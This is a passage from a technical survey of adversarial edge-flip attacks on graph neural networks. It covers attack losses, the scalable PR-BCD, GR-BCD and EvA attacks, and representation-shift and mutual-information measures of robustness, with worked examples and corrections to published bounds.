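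The tanh margin solves this by giving up the first condition. Its gradient is largest at the decision boundary and shrinks on both sides, so a flip keeps gaining weight after its node is misclassified. The gradient then becomes small only once the node is well past the boundary, falling to 0.07 at a score margin of −2. The loss is also capped at 1 per node, which limits what an attack can gain by making an existing error worse.

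The results for a GCN on Cora-ML fit this explanation. The GCN classified 82.7% of the test nodes correctly before the attack, and the figures are its accuracy afterward.

| Loss | Greedy, 5% of edges | PGD, 5% | Greedy, 10% | PGD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 76.7% | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 75.7% | 78.4% | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3% | 76.0% | 64.1% | 73.6% |
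| Tanh margin | 71.7% | 72.6% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

With a 5% budget, replacing cross-entropy with masked cross-entropy raised the damage from the greedy attack from 5.6 to 11.4 points, but added only 0.7 points to the damage from PGD. With a 10% budget, masked cross-entropy made PGD weaker. The tanh margin loss worked well with both attacks.

The choice of loss matters most when the budget is small. With PGD and a budget of 1% of the edges, the tanh margin did 2.5 times the damage of cross-entropy (3.0 points against 1.2), but at 25% it did only 1.4 times the damage. A large budget is enough for all the easy nodes, so the attack then has to target the difficult ones. On OGBN-Arxiv, a loss that puts more weight on confidently classified nodes was slightly better than the tanh margin above 7.5% of the edges. The attack there targeted only 29% of the nodes, but the budget was a percentage of all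 edges, so each attacked node had about four times the usual budget.

Transferred attacks are an exception. Geisler and colleagues also applied the flips computed on the GCN to defended models, including one with their own Soft Median, which replaces the average over neighbours with a weighted average that largely ignores outliers. At a budget of 25%, PGD with cross-entropy reduced this model's accuracy to 68.4%, compared with 71.6% for PGD with the tanh margin. One possible reason is that the tanh margin concentrates on nodes near the GCN's decision boundary, which may not be near the other model's. A tester who relies on a surrogate should therefore try both losses.

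Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, confirmed the advantage of the tanh margin over the Carlini-Wagner loss in their own PGD runs. When the attack could change 5% of the edges, GCN accuracy on Cora fell from 82.0% to 72.3% with the tanh margin and to 75.8% with Carlini-Wagner. On Citeseer the difference was only half a percentage point. Their greedy attack, PGA, excludes robust nodes. It ignores nodes with many links or large margins, since these two properties best predicted whether a node would withstand PGD. PGA lowered accuracy on Cora to 66.3%.

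PGA also tries to exclude nodes the model already misclassifies, but it doesn't use the true labels of the test nodes. Instead, it drops the nodes where the model's two highest scores are closest, because those predictions are most likely to be wrong. This must also remove some correctly classified nodes whose predictions a single flip could have changed.

### The memory cost of considering every pair

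PGD keeps a variable and a gradient for every possible edge flip, and there are 3,665,278 possible flips in Cora and 194,370,186 in Pubmed. Pubmed's full adjacency matrix takes 1.56 GB at 4 bytes per entry. The attack uses 20 GB, about 13 times as much, because backpropagation also stores gradients and intermediate results.

A GNN itself needs far less, since it only has to store the edges that exist. Geisler and colleagues give both sizes:

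| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| OGBN-Products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The attack can't save memory simply by storing only the existing edges, because most of the useful flips add an edge, and a missing edge would have no entry and therefore no gradient. By extrapolation from smaller graphs, a PGD attack on OGBN-Arxiv would need about 1 TB of memory.

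### PR-BCD step by step

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), also by Geisler and colleagues, avoids the full matrix by searching only a small random part of it at a time. This is possible because nearly all flip variables end at zero anyway, as the budget allows only $\Delta$ flips. The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw $b$ pairs of nodes at random. These pairs are the block, and each gets a flip variable just above zero. All other pairs stay as they are in the original graph.
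2. Run the model on the graph with the block's fractional flips, and take a gradient step on the $b$ variables.
3. Project the variables onto the budget, as in ordinary PGD.
4. Keep the promising pairs and draw new ones in place of the rest. The rest means every pair whose variable is zero or, if these are less than half of the block, the half with the lowest values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 400 iterations in the main experiments.
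6. Fine-tune the last block for another 100 iterations with a shrinking step size and no new draws.
7. Go back to the iteration with the highest loss and sample whole flips from its values, again as in PGD.

If the projection leaves a block of six pairs with the values 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, the attack keeps the first three pairs and replaces the other three with new ones. The new pairs share the budget with the ones that were kept, so a new pair stays only if its gradient raises its value by more than the projection subtracts. The block must be larger than the budget, or the attack could not use the whole budget.

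Drawing pairs without repetition is slow on a graphics processor, so the program draws with repetition and discards duplicates. A block of one million pairs loses about 12% to duplicates on Cora-ML, which has 3.9 million pairs, while a block of ten million loses less than 0.1% on OGBN-Arxiv, which has 14.3 billion.

Beyond the model's own memory, PR-BCD needs memory proportional to $b$, not to the square of the number of nodes. The attack and the GCN together used 0.34 GB on Cora-ML, 0.89 GB on Pubmed with a block of 2.5 million, and 4.29 GB on OGBN-Arxiv. Running times are less clear, because the main text gives under two minutes for training and attack together on OGBN-Arxiv, while the appendix gives 1.55 seconds per iteration, or about 13 minutes for the attack alone. According to a footnote, the appendix times include preparation and post-processing. On Pubmed, the appendix figure comes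 to less than three minutes, while Zhu and colleagues report about 35 minutes for PGD, probably on different hardware.

### How large the block has to be

PR-BCD does not evaluate most of the node pairs in a large graph. In four hundred rounds with a block of ten million pairs, it can cover at most about a quarter of the pairs in OGBN-Arxiv and about one in 750 in OGBN-Products. The attack still works, probably because many edge flips are nearly interchangeable. For example, if the attacker wants the model to misclassify a paper on neural networks, it may not matter much which of ten thousand genetics papers they link to it.

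Geisler and colleagues varied the block size with a budget of 10% of the edges. On small graphs, a wide range of sizes did about as much damage as the full attack, and sometimes more. On larger graphs, small blocks were clearly weaker, but running more iterations recovered some of the difference, which suggests that the attack keeps harmful flips once it finds them. Zhu and colleagues also found PR-BCD two to two and a half points stronger than PGD with the tanh margin on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML. Redrawing the block may help the search leave a poor local maximum, but the gap could also arise because the two attacks came from different software libraries.

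A greedy variant, GR-BCD, spreads the budget evenly over the iterations. In each iteration, it draws a new block and makes the flips with the largest gradients in full. It needs no step size, and its block can be smaller than the budget.

### Results on graphs of up to 2.4 million nodes

The 2021 experiments attacked a GCN, with a budget of 10% of the edges. PR-BCD used the tanh margin and GR-BCD used masked cross-entropy. DICE is the gradient-free heuristic from the 2019 comparison.

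| GCN accuracy | No attack | DICE | GR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.7% | 80.9% | 62.2% | 64.5% |
| Pubmed | 78.1% | 75.1% | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 70.6% | 67.1% | 29.2% | 23.5% |
| OGBN-Products | 75.1% | 68.8% | 53.8% | 46.5% |

The greedy variant lowered accuracy by two to three points more than PR-BCD on the two smaller graphs, but PR-BCD lowered it by six to seven points more on the two larger ones. On OGBN-Products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below the 60% that a network ignoring the edges achieves.

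Geisler and colleagues suspect that larger graphs are more fragile but leave a rigorous study to others. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because the GCN lost the largest share of its accuracy on OGBN-Arxiv, even though OGBN-Products has 14 times as many nodes. The budget per attacked node was also unusually high on OGBN-Arxiv.

The greedy variant's lead on small graphs also disappears when the model isn't a plain GCN. In adaptive attacks on the Soft Median model on Cora-ML, again with a budget of 10% of the edges, GR-BCD left accuracy at 74.9% and PR-BCD left it at 69.0%. PR-BCD flips transferred from a GCN had left it at 75.2%. The gradient on the original graph predicts the effect of a whole flip well for a plain GCN, so there is little need to revise early choices, but it is less reliable for the defended model.

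Once the attack itself needs little memory, the model becomes the bottleneck. Training a three-layer GCN on OGBN-Products takes nearly 30 GB. To attack it on a 32 GB processor, Geisler and colleagues had to discard intermediate results and recompute them during backpropagation. The adaptive attack on the Soft Median model did not scale, because that model first computes how likely random walks are to lead from each node to every other node, and differentiating through this step requires a full matrix.

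PR-BCD scaled to the 111 million nodes of Papers100M only in local attacks, which target one node at a time. The attacked model, PPRGo, collects information from a short list of relevant nodes in a single step. PR-BCD needs to consider only the links into the target node, and it used a block of 2,500 pairs and less than 3 GB of memory. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, it changed PPRGo's prediction for 92.5% of the targets, and for 32.5% when PPRGo used the Soft Median.

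### Scalable attacks in 2025 and 2026

More computation does not seem to make PR-BCD much stronger. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) raised PR-BCD's block size from 500 to 4 million and also ran it for more steps, but neither change noticeably improved the attack. They suspect that the search gets stuck in local optima.

Their own attack, EvA, uses neither gradients nor relaxation. Each candidate is a list of $\Delta$ whole flips. The attack starts from random lists, runs the model on each changed graph, and keeps the lists that lower accuracy most. It then joins parts of good lists into new ones and replaces some flips at random. Every new flip must touch an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly, which applies the idea behind masked cross-entropy to the search. EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack, so robustness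 measured only with PR-BCD is likely to be overestimated.

Since EvA needs no gradient, it can maximise the number of errors directly. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues tried other objectives, cross-entropy again wasted budget on nodes that were already misclassified, a margin-based loss did better, and accuracy did best. But PR-BCD already uses the tanh margin, so they don't think the loss explains the whole gap between EvA and PR-BCD.

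EvA stores only lists of flips, so its memory grows with the budget and the number of candidates. But it runs the model once per candidate in every round, and it takes longer than PR-BCD to reach its best result. On large graphs it also has too many combinations to search. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore split the attacked nodes into groups and attack one group after another, each with its share of the budget. For two flips on Cora, a joint search has about $1.3 \times 10^{13}$ ordered choices, while two searches for one flip each have 7.3 million in total. The split search can miss flips that work only in combination with flips from another group. Splitting made no difference on Cora-ML, but it improved EvA's result on OGBN-Arxiv by at least about 8%. It also improved PR-BCD's results on large graphs without a larger block.

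New work still builds on PR-BCD. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* adapts it to payment networks, where two accounts can share many separate transactions and the attacker redirects transactions to other accounts. Full PGD needs a variable for every transaction-account pair, or 100 billion for a million transactions and 100,000 accounts. The adapted attack samples a subset of transactions and, for each one, a subset of accounts. With 10,000 transactions and 100 accounts for each, it needs a million variables, regardless of the network's size. But the sample must contain at least as many transactions as the budget allows the attacker to redirect.

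## Representation shift as a measure of sensitivity

Cross-entropy and the margin losses compare a model's output with a class label. Representation shift instead compares it with what the same model produced before the change:

$$\text{shift} = \|H(A, X) - H(A', X')\|_F$$

The rows of $H$ are the node representations, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The original output takes the place of the correct answer, so computing the shift requires no labels. In the usual Cora experiment, only 140 of the 2,708 documents have training labels, but a tester can compute the shift for every document. The tester can also compute it for a model trained without labels, before anyone has chosen a task for the model.

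Measuring representation shift is useful even when there is no attacker. *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2021) gives the example of brain scans that researchers analyse using a map of the brain's connections. The map is only approximate, and the results should not depend on its errors.

### The shift of a node and of a graph

The shift of node $i$ is $\|h_i - h'_i\|$, the distance between its old and new rows. The squared node shifts add up to the squared shift of the whole matrix, so very different patterns can give the same total. With a hundred nodes, the matrix's shift is 10 whether one node moves by 10 and the rest stay put, or all hundred move by 1. A tester should therefore report the distribution over nodes along with the total.

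A graph classifier pools the node representations into one vector, for example by averaging them or by keeping the largest value in each column. Its decision depends only on this pooled vector, so the shift should be measured there. If two nodes' representations change by +1 and −1 in the same column, the node-level shift is 1.41, but averaging cancels the two changes and leaves the pooled vector unchanged.

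### Worst case, mean and probability

The same edge flips can change the representations a lot for some features and hardly at all for others. Most of the theory studies this through the graph filter, the matrix $g(A)$ that a layer uses to mix the nodes' features before applying the weights and $\sigma$. A GCN's filter is $\hat{A}$. The simplest filter is $A$ itself, which replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. Let $x$ be a single feature, with one number per node, and let $E = g(A') - g(A)$ be the change in the filter. The flips then change the filter's output by $Ex$.

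Kenlay and colleagues take the worst case over all possible features:

$$\max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|Ex\|}{\|x\|} = \|E\|$$

Here $\|E\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $E$ can stretch a vector. It depends only on the filter and the flips, so a tester can compute it without any features. They bound it for the normalised Laplacian, a matrix with the entry $-b_{uv}$ for each pair of linked nodes $u$ and $v$. Here $b_{uv}$ is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' numbers of links. With $b'_{uv}$ for its value after the flips, the bound is

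$$\|E\| \le \max_u \Big[\sum_{v\ \text{deleted}} b_{uv} + \sum_{v\ \text{added}} b'_{uv} + \sum_{v\ \text{kept}} |b_{uv} - b'_{uv}|\Big]$$

The sums run over the neighbours that node $u$ loses, gains and keeps. If the attacker links two nodes that each have only one neighbour, which itself has three links, the bound is 0.67, of which 0.5 comes from the new edge. If each node has 99 such neighbours instead, the bound is 0.04. A filter is therefore stable when the edge flips join or separate well-connected nodes and aren't concentrated around any one node. Two GCN layers apply the filter twice, which at most doubles the bound on the change.

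*On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that the worst-case shift is too pessimistic and uses the mean over features instead. With filter $A$ and features of length 1, adding one edge causes a shift of at most 1, which occurs only if the feature is zero everywhere except at the edge's two ends. In a graph of 2,708 nodes, the mean squared shift over random feature directions is 2/2,708, or about 0.0007.

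Abbahaddou and colleagues use a probability, which they call expected vulnerability:

$$\mathrm{Adv}_\varepsilon = P\big[\,\|f(A', X') - f(A, X)\| > \tau\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $(A, X)$ is a random graph from the data, $(A', X')$ is a random graph within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the tester sets. The worst case and the mean describe the effect of given flips, which an attacker can choose to be as harmful as possible. Expected vulnerability involves no attacker, because the change is random.

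### The mean squared shift

For one random feature, *On the Stability* derives the mean exactly. Written out, the squared shift is a sum over pairs of nodes:

$$\|Ex\|^2 = x^\top E^\top E\, x = \sum_{i,j} x_i x_j\, (E^\top E)_{ij}$$

$E$ is fixed, so taking the mean affects only the products $x_i x_j$. Their means form the second-moment matrix $K$, with $K_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j]$, and therefore

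$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Ex\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\, (E^\top E)_{ij} = \langle K, E^\top E\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices. Each diagonal entry of $K$ measures how large the feature tends to be at that node. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign at the two nodes and negative if it tends to have opposite signs. The mean squared shift depends on the feature distribution only through $K$. The probability that a single draw gives a squared shift of at least ten times the mean is at most 10%.

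With filter $A$, the formula splits into a term for each flip and a term for each two flips that share a node:

$$\langle K, E^\top E\rangle = \sum_{\{u,v\}} (K_{uu} + K_{vv}) + 2\sum_{\{u,v\},\{u,v'\}} \pm K_{vv'}$$

The sign is plus if the attacker adds both edges or deletes both, and minus if they add one and delete the other. In an example with four nodes, 1 and 2 are in one community and 3 and 4 are in another. The matrix $K$ is 1 on the diagonal, 0.5 for two nodes in the same community, and −0.5 for two nodes in different communities.

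Adding the edges 1–3 and 1–4 changes node 1's output by $x_3 + x_4$ and the outputs of nodes 3 and 4 by $x_1$ each. Since $x_3$ and $x_4$ tend to have the same sign, the mean of $(x_3 + x_4)^2$ is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$. Nodes 3 and 4 contribute 1 each, for a total of 5. Adding 1–2 and 1–3 instead changes node 1's output by $x_2 + x_3$, whose terms tend to cancel, so the total is 3. The table also gives the worst case for a feature of length 1, and the mean for the Laplacian filter $D - A$, which multiplies a node's value by its number of links and subtracts its neighbours' values.

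| Flips | Mean squared shift, filter $A$ | Worst case squared, filter $A$ | Mean squared shift, Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1–3 and 1–4 | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| Add 1–2 and 1–3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Delete 1–2, add 1–3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Flip 1–3 and 2–4 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

The worst case is 2 for every pair of flips that shares a node, because a feature concentrated on node 1 always produces a squared shift of 2. It therefore doesn't distinguish the pairs that score 5 from the pair that scores 3. It also ranks the two disjoint flips last, although with these features they shift the representation more than adding 1–2 and 1–3 does.

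(The features in the example have a mean squared length of 4. For features of length 1 with the same correlations, the means for filter $A$ are 1.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1, and none exceeds its worst case.)

The best flips also depend on the filter. Deleting 1–2 and adding 1–3 follows the DICE heuristic, and *On the Stability* offers the formula as an explanation of why DICE works. But with the Laplacian, this pair of flips has the smallest effect of the four. The paper recommends flips of the same type for that filter, because the term for two flips that share a node would then never be negative. This assumes that the mean squared difference between two nodes satisfies the triangle inequality, which is not true in general. If three nodes always have the values 0, 1 and 2, the squared differences from the middle node add up to 2, while the squared difference between the outer nodes is 4. Adding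 both edges at the middle node then has less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

In node classification the features are usually known, so no averaging is necessary. If a tester computes $K$ as $XX^\top$ divided by the number of features, the formula returns the actual squared shift $\|EX\|_F^2$ divided by the same number. The probabilistic view is useful when the features will vary, as with sensor readings that change every hour on a fixed network. The tester can then estimate $K$ from past readings, or assume that neighbouring sensors have similar values.

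### What happens over several layers

The identity is exact only for the filter. A full layer also applies trained weights and $\sigma$, and later layers process what earlier layers have already changed. For $L$ layers in which $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and for $q$ features with the same second moments, the mean squared shift satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H - H'\|_F^2 \;\le\; L\, q\, C^{2L-2} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\|^2 \Big[(L-1)\,\|E\|^2\, \mathrm{tr}\,K + \langle K, E^\top E\rangle\Big]$$

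*On the Stability* prints this bound without the factor $L$, and without it the bound can fail. The proof replaces the squared length of a sum with the sum of the squared lengths, which can be smaller. For two numbers equal to 1, the square of the sum is 4 and the sum of the squares is 2. The bound fails, for example, on a graph of four nodes that all link to each other, when two disjoint edges are deleted so that a ring remains. With filter $A$, two layers, weights of 1 and a constant feature of length 1, the representation shrinks from 9 times the feature to 4 times. The squared shift is 25, but the printed bound is 18. Including the factor $L = 2$ raises the bound to 36.

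$C$ is the most that the filter can stretch a vector, before or after the flips. It is 1 for a GCN, whose averaging keeps values from growing. For a filter that sums over neighbours, $C$ can be as large as the largest number of links any node has, so a node with 100 links can raise the two-layer bound by a factor of 10,000. The norms $\|W^{(l)}\|$ measure how much each layer's weights can enlarge a difference, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,K$ is the mean squared length of a feature.

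Only the last term in the brackets depends on how the features correlate, and its share of the bracketed expression shrinks as the network gets deeper. For features of length 1, the expression lies between $(L-1)\|E\|^2$ and $L\|E\|^2$. Knowing the correlations can therefore lower the bound by at most half with two layers and by at most a fifth with five. For a GCN, the corrected bound is still never larger than an earlier worst-case bound, $L^2 q \prod \|W^{(l)}\|^2 \|E\|^2$, which *On the Stability* quotes for comparison.

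Even with one layer, the flips that change the filter's output most do not always change the representation most. *On the Stability* claims that they do whenever $\sigma$ never decreases. But suppose the weight is 1 and four nodes have no links, two with the value −3 and two with the value 1. Linking the first two changes the filter's output at each from 0 to −3, but $\sigma$ turns −3 into 0, so the representation stays the same. Linking the other two changes the output at each only from 0 to 1, but this does change the representation.

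### Bounding the probability

Abbahaddou and colleagues estimate expected vulnerability by sampling. For feature changes, they draw a distance between 0 and $\varepsilon$, then a random change of that size, and count how often the output moves by more than $\tau$. Their formula accounts for the fact that almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface, so most of the distances drawn are close to $\varepsilon$. With Cora's 1,433 features, half of them exceed $0.9995\varepsilon$. The estimate therefore measures the effect of nearly full-sized changes in random directions, which is much closer to a noise test than to a PGD attack.

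They also state, incorrectly, that low expected vulnerability implies worst-case robustness because the worst changes lie in the same ball. If 1% of the allowed changes exceed the threshold, expected vulnerability is 1%, but an attacker who finds one of them succeeds every time.

Alongside the estimate, they derive upper bounds $\gamma$ on the probability. For a GCN whose features the attacker may change by at most $\varepsilon$ per node, the bound on the largest change at any node is

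$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\|_\infty \; \max_u \hat{w}_u$$

The ratio $\varepsilon/\tau$ compares the permitted input change with the output change that counts as harmful. The product of the weight matrices' largest row sums of absolute values limits how much those matrices can enlarge a change. The factor $\hat{w}_u$ accounts for the graph by summing the weights of all walks of a fixed length from node $u$, where a walk's weight is the product of the GCN's link weights along it. A companion bound for the total change over all nodes replaces the maximum of $\hat{w}_u$ with the sum and uses column sums instead of row sums for the weight matrices.

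Density alone does not raise $\hat{w}_u$, although Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude from $\hat{w}_u$ that feature attacks are more effective on dense graphs. If every node has the same number of links, $\hat{w}_u$ is exactly 1, whether that number is 3 or 300, because the GCN divides by the link counts. Uneven link counts do raise it. For example, if a node has 99 neighbours that have no other links, the weights of all one-step walks from that node add up to about 7.

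Their hardened model, GCORN, is designed to limit the product of the weight norms. Its weight matrices are nearly orthonormal, so their spectral norms are close to 1, but this bound uses row sums, which can still be larger than 1.

For edge changes, with $\varepsilon$ now a limit on the spectral norm of the change in $\hat{A}$, the bound is

$$\gamma = \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}\, \|X\| \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\| \left(1 + L \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\|\right)$$

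The bound includes $\|X\|$ because a changed link passes on features, so larger features have a larger effect. This norm also tends to grow with the size of the graph, and for Cora, with each document's features scaled to length 1, it could be as high as 52. The number of layers $L$ appears because the changed filter acts in every layer. The derivation assumes that the weight norms are at least 1. Adding up the change from each layer directly gives a smaller bound, $L\,\varepsilon\,\|X\|\prod\|W^{(l)}\|/\tau$, which also holds for smaller norms. With two layers and norms of 1, the last two factors of the published bound come to 3, compared with 2 in the direct bound.

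Abbahaddou and colleagues also bound feature attacks on the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up its neighbours' features instead of averaging them:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\tau} \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\|_\infty\, (B\,L\,d_{\max} + \varepsilon)$$

$B$ is a limit on $\|X\|$, and $d_{\max}$ is the highest number of links any node has. This bound must be very loose, because it stays well above zero even when $\varepsilon = 0$ and the attacker changes nothing.

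A probability is never above 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. Suppose every node has three links, the GCN has two layers with weight norms of 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\tau$ is 0.5. Then $\gamma = 0.2$. If the weight norms are 3 instead, $\gamma = 1.8$, which is too large to be informative.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the bound rules out every attack within the limit. The proof first shows that no allowed change can move the output by more than $\gamma\tau$, then uses Markov's inequality to turn this into a probability. In the example with $\gamma = 0.2$, no change can move the output by more than 0.1, so none can exceed the threshold of 0.5, and the true probability is 0 instead of "at most 20%". When $\gamma$ is above 1, the bound gives no information, so it cannot rank two models whose values are both above 1.

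### PGD on the shift

An attack can maximise the shift in place of a label-based loss. *On the Stability* calls its version Prob-PGD. With a budget of $\Delta$ flips, it solves

$$\max_{s \in [0,1]^n} \langle K, E(s)^\top E(s)\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le \Delta$$

Prob-PGD uses the relaxation and projection of Xu and colleagues, but at the end it flips the $\Delta$ pairs with the largest values instead of drawing random graphs. The paper compares it with Wst-PGD, which runs the same search on the worst case $\|E(s)\|^2$.

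The worst-case shift is larger when the edge flips are clustered, whatever the features are. With filter $A$ and a budget of 15 new edges, the squared worst-case shift is 25 if the edges connect every pair among six nodes, 15 if they link one node to 15 others, and 1 if they are disjoint.

Both objectives depend only on the filter, so an attacker who knows the graph and the type of model can use them without the trained weights. A tester who has the weights can instead run PGD on the actual shift $\|H(A,X) - H(A',X)\|_F^2$, which avoids the looseness of the multilayer bound.

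The shift is zero on the unchanged graph ($s = 0$) and can't be negative, so the unchanged graph is a minimum. The squared shift therefore has zero gradient there, and the unsquared shift has no gradient at all. Cross-entropy generally has a nonzero gradient on the unchanged graph, so an edge attack that uses it can start from $s = 0$. Prob-PGD's published pseudocode also starts from $s = 0$, but a program that followed it literally would never change the graph. Starting from small random values, or from values just above zero as PR-BCD does, solves the problem.

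The four-node example shows the search at work. Suppose the graph has no edges yet, the budget is 2, and the candidates are the new edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. With filter $A$ the objective is

$$2\,(s_{12}^2 + s_{13}^2 + s_{14}^2) + s_{13}s_{14} - s_{12}s_{13} - s_{12}s_{14}$$

If all three variables start at 0.1, the gradient is 0.2 for edge 1–2 and 0.4 for the other two. A step of size 1 gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. The next gradients are 0.2, 2.2 and 2.2, which bring the values to 0.5, 2.7 and 2.7. The projection turns these into 0, 1 and 1. After two steps, the search has found edges 1–3 and 1–4, which give a mean squared shift of 5.

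When the filter is $A$, $E$ is linear in the flip variables, so the objective is a convex function of them. A convex function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. With a whole-number budget, every corner is a set of whole flips, so some set of whole flips is at least as good as any fractional solution. The same holds for the Laplacian but not in general for a GCN, because $\hat{A}$ divides by link counts that change with the flips.

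Convexity helps with minimising, but the maximum can still be hard to find because a convex function can have a separate local maximum at many corners. If the search in the example reaches the corner where the variables for edges 1–2 and 1–3 are 1, the gradient is 3 for both edges and 0 for 1–4. Each further step increases those two variables, the projection returns them to 1, and the shift stays at 3. A tester should therefore run the search from several random starts and keep the best result.

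### Why the raw shift needs scaling

The raw shift in the node representations $H$ lets us compare two attacks on one model, but not two models, because it depends on the scale of $H$. In a two-layer GCN, doubling the first layer's weights doubles $H$, and halving the second layer's weights cancels this exactly. Every prediction stays the same, on the original graph and on any changed one, but the shift in $H$ is twice as large.

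Measurements in *On the Stability* illustrate this. With 1,000 random flips on Cora, the mean shift was 93 for a GCN and 974 for a simplified GIN, about ten times as large. The GCN lost 1.8 points of accuracy and the GIN lost 3.2, less than twice as much. Much of the gap in shift probably arises because the GIN sums the features of each node's neighbours.

The relative output distance of Kenlay and colleagues divides the shift by the length of the input. This corrects for the size of the features but not for the size of the representation, so doubling the model's weights still doubles the result. Dividing instead by the length of the original representation, $\|H - H'\|_F / \|H\|_F$, removes the effect of scale. Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a node's old and new vectors, also removes it because it compares only directions. A third option is to divide the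 shift by the mean shift under the same number of random flips on the same model.

The table compares the three for one node, under the assumption that a random flip moves it by 0.5 in the original model.

| Old and new representation | Raw shift | Relative shift | Cosine distance | Ratio to a random flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) to (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 2.8 |
| Same, all values doubled | 2.83 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 2.8 |
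| Same, 10 added to all values | 1.41 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 2.8 |
| (3, 4) to (6, 8) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 10 |

Adding the same vector to every node's representation also leaves the predictions unchanged if the classifier's constant term cancels it, but it can make both the relative shift and the cosine distance much smaller. Subtracting the average representation before computing either measure avoids this. Cosine distance also misses changes in length, which can alter a decision when the classifier has a constant term, and it is undefined for a node whose representation is all zeros.

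Neither rescaling affects the ratio to random flips, but the ratio only measures how much more an attack achieves than chance. A model that reacts strongly to every flip can have a low ratio, so a low ratio alone doesn't show that a model is robust. On Cora, Prob-PGD's shift was 1.1 times the shift from random flips for the GCN and 45 times for the GIN. It makes sense to report the relative shift, after subtracting the average, together with the ratio.

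### Mutual information

Another way to do without labels is to ask how much information about the graph the representation contains. Mutual information, written $I$, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Doubling the representation doesn't change it, so it needs no scaling. *Robust Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Restoration* (2023) uses it in a measure called graph representation vulnerability (GRV):

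$$\mathrm{GRV} = I(S; Z) - I(S'; Z')$$

$S$ is the original graph and $Z$ is its representation; $S'$ and $Z'$ are the attacked graph and its representation. The measure comes from *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, by a different group from the Xu and colleagues who adapted PGD to edges. Mutual information is a property of a distribution, so it can't be computed from one pair of graphs. In practice, each node's neighbourhood serves as one sample.

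GRV compares how much information the representations carry before and after an attack, but it doesn't measure how far they move. *Robust Graph Contrastive Learning with Information Restoration* interprets a small GRV as a sign that the two sets of representations are close to each other. However, if an attack moved every representation far away but still gave different neighbourhoods different vectors, the amount of information could stay the same and GRV would be near zero.

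Wang and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that an encoder can score well by encoding the attack itself. Since $Z'$ depends on the original graph only through the attacked one, the chain rule for mutual information gives

$$I(S'; Z') = I(S; Z') + I(S'; Z' \mid S)$$

The first term on the right is the information that the new representation still contains about the original graph. The second is the information it contains about what the attacker changed. GRV uses only their sum, so an increase in the second term can hide a decrease in the first.

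Suppose each original neighbourhood consists of a random bit followed by a 0. The attacker replaces the second bit with the result of a coin toss. One encoder outputs the first bit, and another outputs 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. The two encoders give identical outputs on original graphs.

| Encoder | Information before the attack | Information after | GRV | Information about the original after |
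|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Whether the bits differ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

Both encoders are perfectly robust as measured by GRV. But after the attack, the output of the encoder that compares the bits is as random as the coin, and no classifier could recover the original bit from it. The quantity to measure is therefore $I(S; Z')$. Wang and colleagues train their encoder to increase it and to reduce the information the output contains about the attack. Estimating $I(S; Z')$ requires the original graph, which is available to a tester who makes the changes but not to someone who receives an already poisoned graph.

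*Learning Robust Representation through Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a related quantity, a contrastive loss, as its attack loss. This loss is low when a model can match the representations of two versions of the same graph. The attack changes edges to raise the loss between the original and changed graphs, using gradients from Zügner and Günnemann's method. Because the loss compares the new representation with the original one, an encoder could not achieve a low loss by encoding only the attacker's changes.

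All of these quantities must be estimated, usually with a small network that learns to tell matching pairs of graphs and representations from mismatched ones. Wang and colleagues point out that existing estimators assume a clean graph and that an attack can make the pairs harder to tell apart. A measured fall in mutual information may therefore partly reflect a worse estimate. A tester can avoid this problem by measuring the shift itself, which can be computed exactly by running the model twice.

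## What representation-shift experiments show, and when a large shift causes errors

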